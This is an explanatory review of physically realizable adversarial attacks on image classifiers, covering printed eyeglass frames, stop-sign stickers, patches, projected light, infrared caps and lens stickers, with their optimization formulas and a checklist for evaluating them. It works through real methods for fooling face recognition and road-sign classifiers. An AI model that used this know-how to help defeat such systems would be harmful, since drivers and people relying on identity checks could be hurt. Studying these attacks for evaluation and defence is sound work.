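# Physically realizable adversarial attacks on image classifiers: the three criteria and how simulation compares with physical tests

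## What a physically realizable attack is, and the three criteria that define it

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and assigns it a label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 45". A physically realizable attack is a change to an object in the world that makes the classifier mislabel photographs of it. Examples include a few stickers on a road sign or a printed pattern on a pair of glasses. An attacker can alter a road sign without access to a car's computer. Work on fooling neural networks in this way dates from about 2016, when classifiers were starting to be used in cars, surveillance cameras and access-control systems.

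*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019; published at ICLR 2020) defines a physically realizable attack by three criteria: someone can carry it out on a real object, it arouses little suspicion, and it causes misclassification. The paper studies these attacks only in digital simulation, with stickers and glasses drawn as pixels onto existing image files. Anyone judging whether a published attack threatens a working system therefore needs to know both what the criteria require and how the experimenters tested the attack.

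### What a classifier returns, and how an attacker changes it

A classifier assigns each label a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The label with the highest probability becomes the answer, although the system's operator may set a threshold and reject any answer below it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labeled the picture "banana" with a probability of 97 percent.

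An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Authors differ on how much alteration the term allows. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the term for inputs modified "very slightly". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses it for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles one the model previously classified correctly. Physical attacks need the broader definition because they can involve obvious changes, such as stickers on a stop sign.

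Most of the research nonetheless grew out of small alterations, and its standard formulation reflects that. Let x be the image, y its correct label and f(x) the classifier's probabilities. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a set of numbers to add to the pixel values, that solves this problem:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.03 at a probability of 0.97 and about 4.6 at 0.01, so raising the loss lowers the correct label's probability until another label becomes more probable. The limit ε applies to the l_p norm of δ, which measures the size of the change in a way that depends on p. The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, l_2 is the straight-line distance between the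 original and altered images, and l_0 is the number of altered pixels.

The formula describes an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising it for the true one. Both attacks are easiest for a white-box attacker, who knows the model's structure and parameters and can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Few real attackers know this much, but the US standards agency, NIST (2025), says the main reason for assuming this knowledge is to test against the worst case.

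Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the calculation in small steps and pulls the perturbation back inside the limit after each one. Wu and colleagues ran it against a model they had trained to tell ten people apart. Changing each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, reduced the model's accuracy from 98.94 percent to zero.

The norm limit is a poor proxy for whether people would notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in any l_p norm. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) similarly argues that the norm captures human perception inadequately, even though attackers commonly minimize it to hide their changes.

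### The attacker in front of the camera

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The formula implies a threat model in which the attacker receives a finished photograph, adds δ to it and gives the result to the classifier. This fairly describes someone getting a picture past an automatic filter on a website. According to Kurakin and colleagues, all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had assumed this kind of attacker.

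An attacker who controls only a physical object cannot edit the image's pixels directly. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), a study of face recognition, observes that such attackers may control only their own appearance, while lighting, pose and distance also affect the digital image. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) adds that an attacker can alter a road sign but not its background, which changes as the camera moves. The attacker prints the stickers before the photograph x exists, so one fixed pattern has to work in many future pictures, even after the printer and lens lose fine detail.

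This attacker has more freedom in one respect, which is how much each pixel may change. Physical attacks replace the tight norm limit over the whole image with a mask, a map of zeros and ones that marks the pixels the attacker may change. The glasses in the 2016 study cover about 6.5 percent of the face image, and the colours within that area may change by a large amount, whereas Kurakin and colleagues could change every pixel, but only slightly.

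Digital and physical attacks can overlap. Kurakin and colleagues printed digitally altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier, even though they had not adjusted the alterations for the camera. However, they were photographing pictures of objects rather than the objects themselves. Eykholt and colleagues make this distinction, remarking that such works "do not modify physical objects".

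### The three criteria

Wu and colleagues stand on the same side of that line. Their attacks modify "the actual object being photographed" and have three characteristics:

1. The attack "can be implemented in the physical space". Their example is modifying the stop sign.
2. The attack "has low *suspiciousness*". They put this into practice by "modifying only a small part of the object", with a modification "similar to common 'noise' that obtains in the real world".
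3. The attack "causes misclassification by state-of-the-art deep neural network".

They explain what they mean by suspiciousness with the example of a stop sign. Most people would take stickers on the sign for vandalism, they write, but a printed poster covering it would look highly suspicious. They did not test this judgement on anyone, and the claim about the poster is open to dispute. Eykholt and colleagues had tried a poster of a stop sign with faint alterations, which their classifier read as a speed limit sign in every photograph. A passing driver might find that less odd than a sign with black and white blocks stuck to it. But when Eykholt and colleagues attacked a microwave and a coffee mug, they chose stickers because a whole new printed surface "may raise suspicions".

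The wording doesn't require the altered image to be close to the original, as a norm limit does. A person walking past a sign has no clean copy to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues make the same distinction between "indistinguishable" perturbations and "non-suspicious" inputs, which only need to look real to a human. They searched for a product or service where an attacker needed the change to be indistinguishable, and found no compelling example.

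The misclassification criterion does not specify a success rate. It also refers to the state of the art, which changes over time, so an attack that met the criterion in 2019 may not meet it against a current model.

In one of the three earlier attacks used as cases, Sharif and colleagues computed a colour pattern for eyeglass frames, printed it on glossy paper and fixed it to a real pair of glasses. The wearer could then "dodge" recognition (an untargeted attack) or impersonate a particular person (a targeted attack).

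For the stop-sign attack, Eykholt and colleagues arranged black and white stickers to pass for graffiti or street art. They tested two layouts on a real stop sign. With the more successful one, their classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 percent of the frames they sampled from a moving car.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern meant to make a classifier mislabel any object it is placed on or beside. Brown and colleagues made a universal patch, so one design works in any scene. When they placed it next to a banana, VGG16 classified the image as a toaster with 99 percent confidence. A plain picture of a toaster, which they tested as a control, was far less effective.

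The patch does not clearly meet the criterion of low suspiciousness. Brown and colleagues wanted to show what an attacker can do without keeping changes imperceptible. They argue that many models run without a human checking each input, and that people who do notice the patch may take it for art. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* calls it visible but "arguably inconspicuous". A version disguised with a tie-dye pattern kept much of its effectiveness, which strengthens the case for including the patch, but the plain version meets the criterion only if people take it for an ordinary sticker.

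### From attacks that people wore to attacks that people could wear

The requirement that an attack be both feasible and unobtrusive goes back to 2016, when Sharif and colleagues presented a new class of attacks that are "physically realizable and inconspicuous". Earlier attempts to defeat face recognition and detection had used 3D-printed masks, heavy makeup and glasses that shone near-infrared light into the camera. Some of these worked, but they could draw attention to the wearer. Sharif and colleagues wanted attacks that neither a person at the scene nor one watching the camera feed would notice, because an unobtrusive attack survives a cursory investigation and lets the attacker blame the machine.

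That paper treats physical realizability as something to test by experiment, because success in a digital environment "does not guarantee that the attack will be physically realizable". Three of the researchers wore the printed frames and posed for 30 to 50 photographs in each session. For one wearer, the first frames failed completely against one of the two models. The researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service, using glasses added digitally to the image, and noted that they had not tried to carry out this attack physically. They left to future work whether their method of hiding from face detectors would work physically.

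Wu and colleagues use the term differently. Because their purpose is defence, they don't build physical attacks or address printability and robustness to many viewpoints. Instead, they simulate the stickers on digital images. They call these attacks "physically realizable" because "it is possible to realize them in practice", and they consider the simulated attacker somewhat stronger than a real one. For simplicity, they also use "physical attacks" as a synonym, which could lead readers to mistake their simulated results on stop signs for tests with real signs.

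Between 2016 and 2019, the meaning of the phrase shifted from attacks that people had printed and worn to attacks that they could print and wear. The later usage is reasonable for frames and stickers as types of attack, since other researchers had built both, but it is less well supported for any particular pattern. Wu and colleagues computed new patterns, and nobody printed them. To keep the distinction clear, we can call an attack "physically executed" if somebody has built it, placed it in a scene and photographed it.

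NIST uses the looser sense of the term, describing physically realizable attacks as those that "can be implemented feasibly in the physical world". Its entry gives the glasses and the stop-sign stickers as examples but does not mention whether an attack would make bystanders suspicious. An attack may therefore meet NIST's definition and fail the one from 2019.

### What each criterion keeps out

A physically realizable attack must be one that someone could build. Without this requirement, ordinary l_p-bounded attacks on image files would count as physical ones. Sharif and colleagues ran simulations in which the attacker could alter any pixel of her face. Every attempt at dodging or impersonation succeeded, and the changes were probably too faint for a person to see. Sharif and colleagues nevertheless call these attacks "far from practical", because nobody can alter a living face that precisely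 and the changes are often smaller than the errors that printing and photographing introduce.

Without the low-suspiciousness criterion, cruder attacks also qualify. Gilmer and colleagues give several examples for a stop sign, such as putting a bag over it, covering it with a picture of another sign, or knocking it down. None of these requires knowledge of machine learning, and a fallen sign defeats the classifier in any light and from any angle. Gilmer and colleagues raise this as an objection to the field, since someone who wants to make self-driving cars crash would have little reason to compute adversarial stickers.

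The best defense of the suspiciousness criterion, made in 2016, is that an attack that looks like an accident or a prank lasts longer and is easier to deny. Gilmer and colleagues grant that this would help an attacker, but not that an attacker needs it. How much it matters depends on whether anyone is watching. NIST reports that ID.me, a face-verification service that several US state agencies used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes and pictures of others, presumably with no guard watching. An evaluator who applied the suspiciousness criterion to such a service would exclude attacks like these.

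Gilmer and colleagues argue that an impostor at a checkpoint with a human guard would prefer a good prosthetic face to patterned glasses, because the prosthetic also fools the guard. Such a face can be built, causes misclassification, and arouses no suspicion if it is good enough. Only the working rule about "a small part of the object" excludes it. That rule suits a study of stickers and glasses, but someone evaluating the security of a checkpoint has little reason to adopt it.

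If an attack did not have to cause misclassification, any graffiti on a sign would count as one. Eykholt and colleagues show a photograph of a real vandalized stop sign beside their own altered sign, and the two look like the same kind of vandalism. To distinguish attacks from ordinary graffiti, they count a success only when the classifier misreads the altered sign but correctly reads a clean one photographed from the same distance and angle. The requirement does not restrict how the attacker finds the pattern, and perhaps it should not, since several images immediately escaped recognition when Sharif and colleagues tried randomly coloured glasses on Face++.

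### The questions for an evaluator, in order

Later papers mostly ask for more than a single misclassified photograph. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that a patch may be little threat in practice if it works only from a single hand-picked viewpoint, and measures the range of viewpoints and distances over which the patch works. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) lists among its design criteria that an attack should work across different cameras and classifiers, withstand changes in light and distance, and cost little to deploy. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) calls for reports on how long an attack persists and how realistic the object carrying it is.

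With these additions, the criteria become questions to ask in order. This order saves work because even a perfect success rate in simulation has little bearing on deployment if nobody could make the pattern.

1. What does the attacker want, know and control? The answer should say whether any wrong label will do, whether the attacker has the model's parameters, and whether a person is watching.
2. Could someone make this change to the real object, leaving the background and the image file alone?
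3. Would a person at the scene, or one watching the camera feed, think that an attack was under way? If nobody is there to notice, the evaluator should also consider the bag, the mask and the fallen sign.
4. Does the classifier label the untouched object correctly and the altered one wrongly, under otherwise equal conditions? For a targeted attack, the wrong label must be the chosen one.
5. Did anyone build the attack and photograph it, or did the researchers draw it onto existing images?
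6. Over what range of distances, angles and lighting does it keep working, and on which other models?

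## Criterion one: checking that the attack can be built

An attack that always succeeds on image files can still fail when somebody tries to make it. In whole-face simulations by Sharif and colleagues, every attempt succeeded with a mean change of only 1.7 per pixel of the face, on a scale of 0 to 255. When the researchers printed and scanned perturbations, the scans differed from the files by a mean of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the change that the attack relied on.

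They don't report testing a printed whole-face pattern, so they infer that printing errors would defeat one by comparing the two numbers. A scanner is also an easy test, because it holds the page flat and lights it evenly.

### Why some faint patterns survive printing

Kurakin and colleagues' printed pictures often still fooled the classifier, and some of their changes were just as faint. For each setting, they printed clean and altered versions of 102 images and photographed them in normal indoor light, with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page. They used QR codes in the corners of the sheets to crop and straighten the photos.

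They compared three ways of computing the changes. The "fast" method takes a single step and moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps away from the correct label. The "least-likely class" method takes many small steps towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

The table shows what they call the destruction rate. Of the altered images that fooled the classifier as files, this is the share that it labeled correctly again after printing and photographing.

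| Largest change per pixel value | Fast | Basic iterative | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

These results are compatible with the scanning experiment. At a limit of 2, the setting closest to the mean change of 1.7, printing and photography undid 61 to 82 percent of the attacks, so an average error of 22.9 erases most patterns that faint, but not all. The attacker chooses the small changes so that together they push the classifier in one direction, whereas the printer's errors are not chosen to affect the classifier. Some of those errors probably also shift whole areas of colour together, which preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels.

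In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Kurakin and colleagues applied one distortion at a time to 1,000 altered image files. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5 percent of the fast and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20 percent of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90 percent of the iterative attacks. Losing fine detail is therefore much worse for the attacker than an overall change in brightness or contrast, and a single average error doesn't distinguish between the two.

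High confidence on the digital file also does not predict that an image will still fool the classifier after being photographed. When the researchers kept only images that had fooled the classifier with a probability of at least 0.8, the destruction rate for the least-likely-class method at a limit of 16 rose from 72.2 to 87.5 percent. They suggest that iterative methods reach such confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that photography breaks.

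More recent work further weakens the argument from 1.7 and 22.9. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the printing experiment, but at each step of the search they printed the current image, photographed it and measured the classifier's loss on the photograph. To decide how to change the file, they assumed that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, which is roughly true even when the printed colour is wrong.

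Ordinary PGD with a limit of 4 left three of six photographed images correctly labeled. After 12 rounds of a search that included the printer, the classifier labeled none of the six correctly, compared with five of the six clean photographs. The new patterns were weaker as files, where the classifier still got three of six right, so a test on the files alone would have underrated them.

The experiment used six flat pictures, one printer and one phone, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would work elsewhere. It does show that an attacker can sometimes work around printing errors larger than the pattern itself. Altering a living face that precisely is still difficult.

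### What changes between the file and the photograph

A printer cannot produce some of the colours that a screen can, and it produces others inaccurately. An attacker can correct the inaccuracy if it is the same every time. Sharif and colleagues recorded which colour their printer produced for each colour requested, then requested whichever one came out closest to the colour they wanted. This doesn't work when the colours vary from one print to the next, as Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) found with commercial full-colour 3D printing in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*.

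The pattern then has to fit a surface. Paper on the front of a pair of glasses stays nearly flat, but a pattern on a toy turtle curves around the shell, and each viewpoint shows a different part of it at a slant. The pattern also has to be small enough for the surface. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied decals on vehicles seen from above and required each decal to fit on a single flat panel. In an image file, a decal can stretch from the cab of a truck across the gap to the cargo bed, but nobody could stick that decal on a real truck.

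Lighting changes the brightness and colour of the finished object, a slanted view compresses the pattern, and distance removes its detail. In the aerial study, the decal was 2 metres wide and 256 dots across, and each pixel of the photograph covered 5.6 centimetres of ground. The decal was therefore only about 36 pixels wide in the photograph, and about seven dots across were blurred into each pixel. In simulated near-overhead views, attacks on one model succeeded 69.1 percent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up and 3.6 percent from 50 to 63 metres.

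The camera's sensor adds noise, and software then crops and resizes the photograph to the size the classifier requires. For the face-recognition networks, this was 224 by 224 pixels, of which the glasses covered about 3,260. Enlarging the image of a small, distant object cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

### Rules that keep a pattern buildable

Attackers try to anticipate these losses while they compute the pattern. Sharif and colleagues confined all changes to the glasses. They drew frames of a solid colour, such as yellow, onto a photograph of the wearer and then adjusted the colours step by step. At each step they also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses move on the face.

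They also required one pattern to work on a whole set of photographs, which they took of the wearer in advance without the frames. For impersonation, the full problem was:

minimize over r: Σ_{x∈X} L(f(x + r), c) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

Here r is the colour pattern on the frames, X is the set of photographs, c is the person to impersonate and L is the loss for that label. The other two terms penalize patterns that would print or photograph badly, and the constants κ₁ and κ₂, set to 0.15 and 0.25, weight these terms. Using a set of photographs makes the pattern robust only to the variation they contain. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and changed their pose slightly.

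TV stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly the pattern changes from one pixel to the next:

TV(r) = Σ_{i,j} √((r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})²)

The penalty compares each pixel with the neighbour below it and the neighbour to its right. In a square of 10 by 10 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, and counting only pixels that have both neighbours, a fine checkerboard scores about 115, because all 81 of these pixels differ from both neighbours and contribute √2 each. If the left half is black and the right half white, the score is 9. The penalty therefore pushes the search towards broad patches of colour, which a camera is more likely to capture and which look more natural.

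The non-printability score (NPS) penalizes colours that the printer cannot reproduce. For one pixel of colour p̂, it is:

NPS(p̂) = ∏_{p∈P} |p̂ − p|

P is a list of printable colours, and |p̂ − p| is the distance between two colours, taken here as the straight-line distance between their red, green and blue values. Multiplying the distances means that a pixel scores zero if it matches any colour on the list. The score for the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. Suppose a printer can produce only black (0, 0, 0) and white (1, 1, 1):

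| Colour | Distance from black | Distance from white | NPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Light grey (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 1.56 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Red (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The score depends on every printable colour in the list, not just the nearest one. If the same printer could also produce pure red, the score for mid-grey would fall from 0.75 to 0.65, although the nearest printable colour would be no closer. Scores computed from different lists are therefore not comparable. Because NPS is only a penalty, the search may keep an unprintable colour if it helps fool the classifier enough to outweigh the penalty.

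To make their list of printable colours, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of all colours and photographed it. This gave them at least 10,000 colours, which they reduced to 30 to keep the calculation manageable.

### Preparing one pattern for many views

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the set of photographs with simulated views. Athalye and colleagues introduced it, and Brown and colleagues used it to make their patch. The attacker chooses a range of conditions, T, and looks for a pattern that works on average across them:

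maximize over x′: E_{t∼T}[log P(y_t | t(x′))] − λ · E_{t∼T}[d(t(x′), t(x))]

The original surface pattern is x and the altered one is x′. Each t is a randomly drawn set of conditions that turns the pattern into a picture of the object, and E is the average over such draws. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label y_t. The second penalizes visible differences, measured by d, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

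For 3D objects, the computer renders 40 views, averages the results, adjusts the pattern, replaces some of the views and repeats. The researchers let the object rotate freely and the brightness vary from half to double. They also added camera noise and let each colour channel vary by up to 30 percent to allow for the printer's inconsistency.

They then printed a turtle designed to be labeled "rifle" and a baseball designed to be labeled "espresso", and photographed each 100 times while moving around it. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. For the baseball, the figures were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. These photographs show the objects themselves from many sides, so they are better evidence that the attack can be built than photographs of a flat printed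 picture.

Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen range. Their range was wide for rotation and light but narrow for distance, which varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units in the simulation. Widening the range generally requires a stronger pattern, which people may notice more easily. An evaluator therefore learns little from the statement that an attack "uses EOT" without knowing the ranges.

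Another approach is to learn the distortions from examples. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes a method called D2P. Its developers printed and rephotographed many images to study how the photographs differ from the originals. They combined the resulting simulation with EOT and photographed their printed attacks every 15 degrees from −60 to 60 degrees.

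### What measured inks add

Shrestha and colleagues object that researchers usually calculate the non-printability score (NPS) from a generic list of colours instead of measuring the printer. They unfairly include the original glasses study in this criticism, although its list came from a printed and photographed palette. Their own method is stricter, however, because it restricts the pattern to measured colours during the search instead of penalizing other colours.

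Researchers printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and measured how much the printed colours differed from the requested ones. The median difference was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a standard scale of perceived colour difference on which a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were also about 46 percent less vivid on average.

To see how much this matters, they computed pairs of decals that differed only in the colours allowed. In each pair, one decal could use an evenly spaced set of digital colours and the other only colours from the measured chart. They repeated the comparison with three random starting points. The models were segmentation models, which label every pixel, and detectors, which locate objects in a scene, rather than image classifiers in the sense used so far.

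In simulation, the effect of using fewer colours depended on the model. The printable decal was clearly stronger against three of the six conventional segmentation models, by 12 percentage points in the largest case. It was weaker by about 12 points against a segmentation model that takes its categories from a text prompt, and slightly weaker against two of the four detectors. The researchers found that neither the number of colours nor their vividness explained the gains. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and matching lightness and vividness gave success rates from 3.5 to 13.6 percent.

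An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of printing for the printer and model in question, rather than subtract a fixed amount from the digital result. Evidence from classifiers is still missing.

The researchers also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. None of the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights showed a successful attack. With no successes in n independent trials, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 13.3 percent for 21 trials. The simulated rate of 12.1 percent is below that limit, so the test could not show that the printed decal worked less well than the simulation predicted. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and if each position counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 35 percent.

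### Attacks that print nothing on the object

Some attacks use light or alter the camera's view instead of putting a printed pattern on the object. The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022, since extended to 2025) counts both manipulating real objects and interfering with the camera's imaging as physical attacks. The definition by Wu and colleagues covers only changes to the object, so it is unclear whether some of these attacks count as physical under it. The access an attacker needs also varies widely.

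**Projected light.** Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, shone patterns from an office projector onto ten toys, one for each of their classifier's labels. The attacker needs a clear line from the projector to the object and enough control of the surrounding light for the pattern to show. To search for a pattern, the attacker also needs the classifier's probabilities after each attempt, but not its parameters. A projector can only add light, so it cannot darken a bright surface.

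The experimenters compared their optimized pattern with plain white light and a randomly placed square. White light alone cut the mean probability of "airplane" from 1.00 to 0.15, and the optimized pattern cut it to 0.13. None of the light affected four of the toys. The attack is easy to build, but the computed pattern contributed little for several toys. This weakens it as a demonstration of an adversarial pattern, although plain white light might be enough for an attacker.

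**Infrared lamps on a cap.** Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Mask*, mounted small infrared lamps under the peak of a cap to light the wearer's face. People cannot see infrared light, but many cameras record it as pale purple. The wearer needs no access to the camera, but the camera must not filter out infrared. To impersonate someone, the attacker also needs a photograph of that person and a copy of the face-recognition model.

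For dodging, three lamps were enough to stop the software from finding a face in any frame of a five-second video. Face detection runs before recognition, so the recognition model never received a face to misclassify. For impersonation, one wearer adjusted the lamps to imitate four people, all of whom the model already scored as fairly similar to him. The reported success rate of over 70 percent comes from a larger test on image files and applies only to the most similar pairs. For the least similar pairs tested, the rate was between 14 and 19 percent.

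The researchers estimated the radiation on the face at about 2,100 watts per square metre, roughly 50 percent more than sunlight. For safety, they limited exposure in the physical tests to one minute at a time, followed by a five-minute break. An evaluator should therefore ask how long anyone could wear the device, as well as whether it can be built.

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, placed a mostly transparent sticker with small coloured dots over a camera lens. The dots appear as faint blurs in every picture, so one sticker affects all objects of the chosen class. The attacker has to touch the camera but does not have to alter the objects being photographed. In this study, the attacker also knew the model.

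This study also uses the most direct method of keeping a pattern buildable. Before designing the attack, the researchers printed and photographed 50 single dots and measured the size, softness and transparency of the blurs. They then let the search choose only positions and a colour from a list of ten. The measurements showed that below a certain size, shrinking a printed dot makes its blur fainter rather than smaller, a limit that a simulation might have missed.

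A simulated attack that was not restricted to printable dots made the classifier label 83 percent of street-sign images "projector", but it needed bright colours and opaque dots that no transparent sticker could reproduce. Simulated attacks with six printable dots had an average success rate of 33 percent across 50 other target labels. Because the target labels differ, the gap between these rates shows only roughly how much the restrictions weaken the attack. With real stickers on the camera, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in between 43 and 61 percent of the frames in each of five videos.

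Of these three attacks, the lens sticker fits the 2019 definition least well because the object never changes. It may still be a serious threat to an unattended camera within reach of the public. An attacker would first need a way to reach a camera on a high pole or inside a locked vehicle.

### Evidence to ask for

For an attack that somebody claims to have built, an evaluator should ask for:

- **The object and how it was made.** This means photographs of the finished object, the original file, and details of the printer, material and surface. For light, it means the power of the source and its distance from the object.
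- **Measured colours.** A printed chart from the same printer and material is better evidence than a low NPS, especially if the score comes from a generic list.
- **Photographs of the real object in use.** A photograph of a printed picture leaves out the object's shape and usually its surroundings. The report should also explain how the pictures were cropped, since markers at the corners of a sheet make alignment easier than it would be on a street.
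- **The range of conditions.** The distances, angles and lighting in the search and the tests should match those at the site.
- **A comparison with something ordinary.** Besides the untouched object, the tests should include an ordinary addition of the same size or brightness, such as plain frames or white light. In the aerial simulations, one detector missed 5.3 percent of vehicles with the optimized decal and 4.9 percent with an ordinary design.
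- **The number of separate set-ups.** A thousand frames from one video are not a thousand independent tests.
- **The access required.** The report should state what the attacker touched and whether she could see the model's answers while adjusting the attack.

If the attack exists only as a simulation, the evaluator can check whether the pattern stays on a real surface, uses measured colours and allows for realistic changes of view. Passing these checks makes it more plausible that someone could build the attack, but a printed sample would be better evidence and need not be expensive. Sharif and colleagues paid about 22 cents to print each pair of frames.

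## Criterion two: checking that people would not find it suspicious

A printed sample also makes the second criterion testable, because people can look at it. Wu and colleagues require low suspiciousness, which depends on who sees the object and where, so nobody can calculate it from the image alone. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues wrote that the inconspicuousness of their glasses was subjective and that only studies with human subjects could measure it adequately. They left such a study to future work.

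### Unseen, ordinary-looking and deniable

Researchers use words like "stealthy" and "inconspicuous" for several properties. A change may be imperceptible, or it may be visible but look ordinary, like a patterned pair of glasses. It may also be deniable, meaning that the attacker can credibly blame chance or a fault once somebody notices a problem.

Sharif and colleagues accept changes that people cannot perceive and changes that "seem natural and not representative of an attack". They treat deniability as a benefit of both. In their example, a shopper who wants to avoid face recognition in stores could plausibly claim that the software had made a mistake.

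An attack can have one of these properties without the others. People nearby cannot see the light from the infrared cap that Zhou and colleagues built, but its wearer would struggle to explain the lamps to a guard who inspected it. Stickers on a stop sign are easy to see, but people who take them for vandalism will not suspect an attack on a car's software. A road crew may still clean the sign, which would end the attack. An evaluator should therefore ask separately how likely people are to suspect an attack and how likely they are to remove it.

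The classifier's output can also arouse suspicion. Sharif and colleagues point out that a misidentified face may alert the authorities more readily than an undetected one, for instance at an airport checkpoint that compares faces with a list of expected passengers. Ordinary-looking glasses would not help a traveller there if the software identified him as someone who was not on the list.

### The bystander and the person watching the feed

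The 2016 definition covers two observers, a person at the scene and a person watching the camera feed. The person at the scene sees the object itself, often from several angles, but perhaps only for a moment and without knowing how the software classified it. The person watching the feed sees a smaller, flatter picture but may be able to replay it and see the software's classification beside it.

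A bystander looking at the face or object sees no trace of the infrared light or the lens sticker, but both leave marks that someone watching the camera feed could notice.

An attacker's need to look innocent also depends on whose side the observer is on. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a boxing match illegally and crops the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers can see the cropping but will not report it because they want to watch the match. In another example, someone posts compromising pictures to harass the person in them, and the viewers are neutral third parties. Of these observers and a guard at a checkpoint, only the guard gives the attacker a strong reason to look innocent, because the guard works for the defender.

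### Why a small area is not enough

Wu and colleagues use the working rule that an attack should alter only a small part of the object, in a way that resembles common "noise" in the real world. When designing their defence, they keep mainly the first half of this rule, writing that avoiding suspicion limits an attack's size "but not necessarily its shape or location". This simplification is convenient for simulating attacks but is a poor test of what people would notice.

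Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tested altered images on people. Their method, AdvCam, makes an adversarial pattern take on the style of a reference picture, such as stains or snow on a sign. They recruited 130 people online, showed them altered images one at a time, and asked whether each was "natural and realistic". From 1,953 answers, the results were:

| Attack | Area it could alter | Judged natural and realistic |
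|---|---|---|
| AdvCam | The main object | 80.7% |
| PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 16 | The main object | 77.3% |
| Adversarial patch | A circle inside the main object | 19.0% |

The patch did by far the worst despite having the smallest area, so the appearance of the altered area mattered more than its size.

A patch's location probably also affects whether people find it suspicious. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put their adversarial patches around the edge of signs because, they argue, drivers look at the number or symbol in the middle. Their argument is plausible, and a rule based only on area would not distinguish a patch over the digits of a speed limit sign from one around the rim.

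The second half of the rule concerns appearance, but which "noise" is common depends on the object and the neighbourhood. Stickers are common on city street signs but would look very odd on someone's forehead. Eyeglass frames don't fit the word "noise" well, because people wear them on purpose.

Small pixel changes can also be a misleading sign that people would not be suspicious. When Sharif and colleagues tried to hide faces from a detector in simulation, they first had to change each pixel of the face by a mean of 16.06, which was noticeable. After they added accessories, including a blond wig, bright contact lenses and a winter hat, the mean change fell to 3.01. They counted this as a gain in deniability. However, the second figure does not include the accessories, and a person wearing several of them indoors might attract more attention than before.

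### How real the patterned glasses looked

Three years after the first glasses, the same team carried out the human study in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019). They had first tried to write rules for ordinary-looking frames, such as symmetric or repeating patterns, but these had limited success, partly because real frames are not always symmetric. They then had a neural network learn from examples instead. They collected 8,340 pictures of glasses from web searches and transferred the colours and textures to a single frame shape.

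Their method, which they call an adversarial generative net, uses three networks. A generator turns 25 random numbers into a frame pattern. A discriminator learns to distinguish these patterns from the real designs. The third network is the face recognizer under attack, which stays unchanged. Each update to the generator combines two directions of change:

d = κ · d₁ + (1 − κ) · d₂

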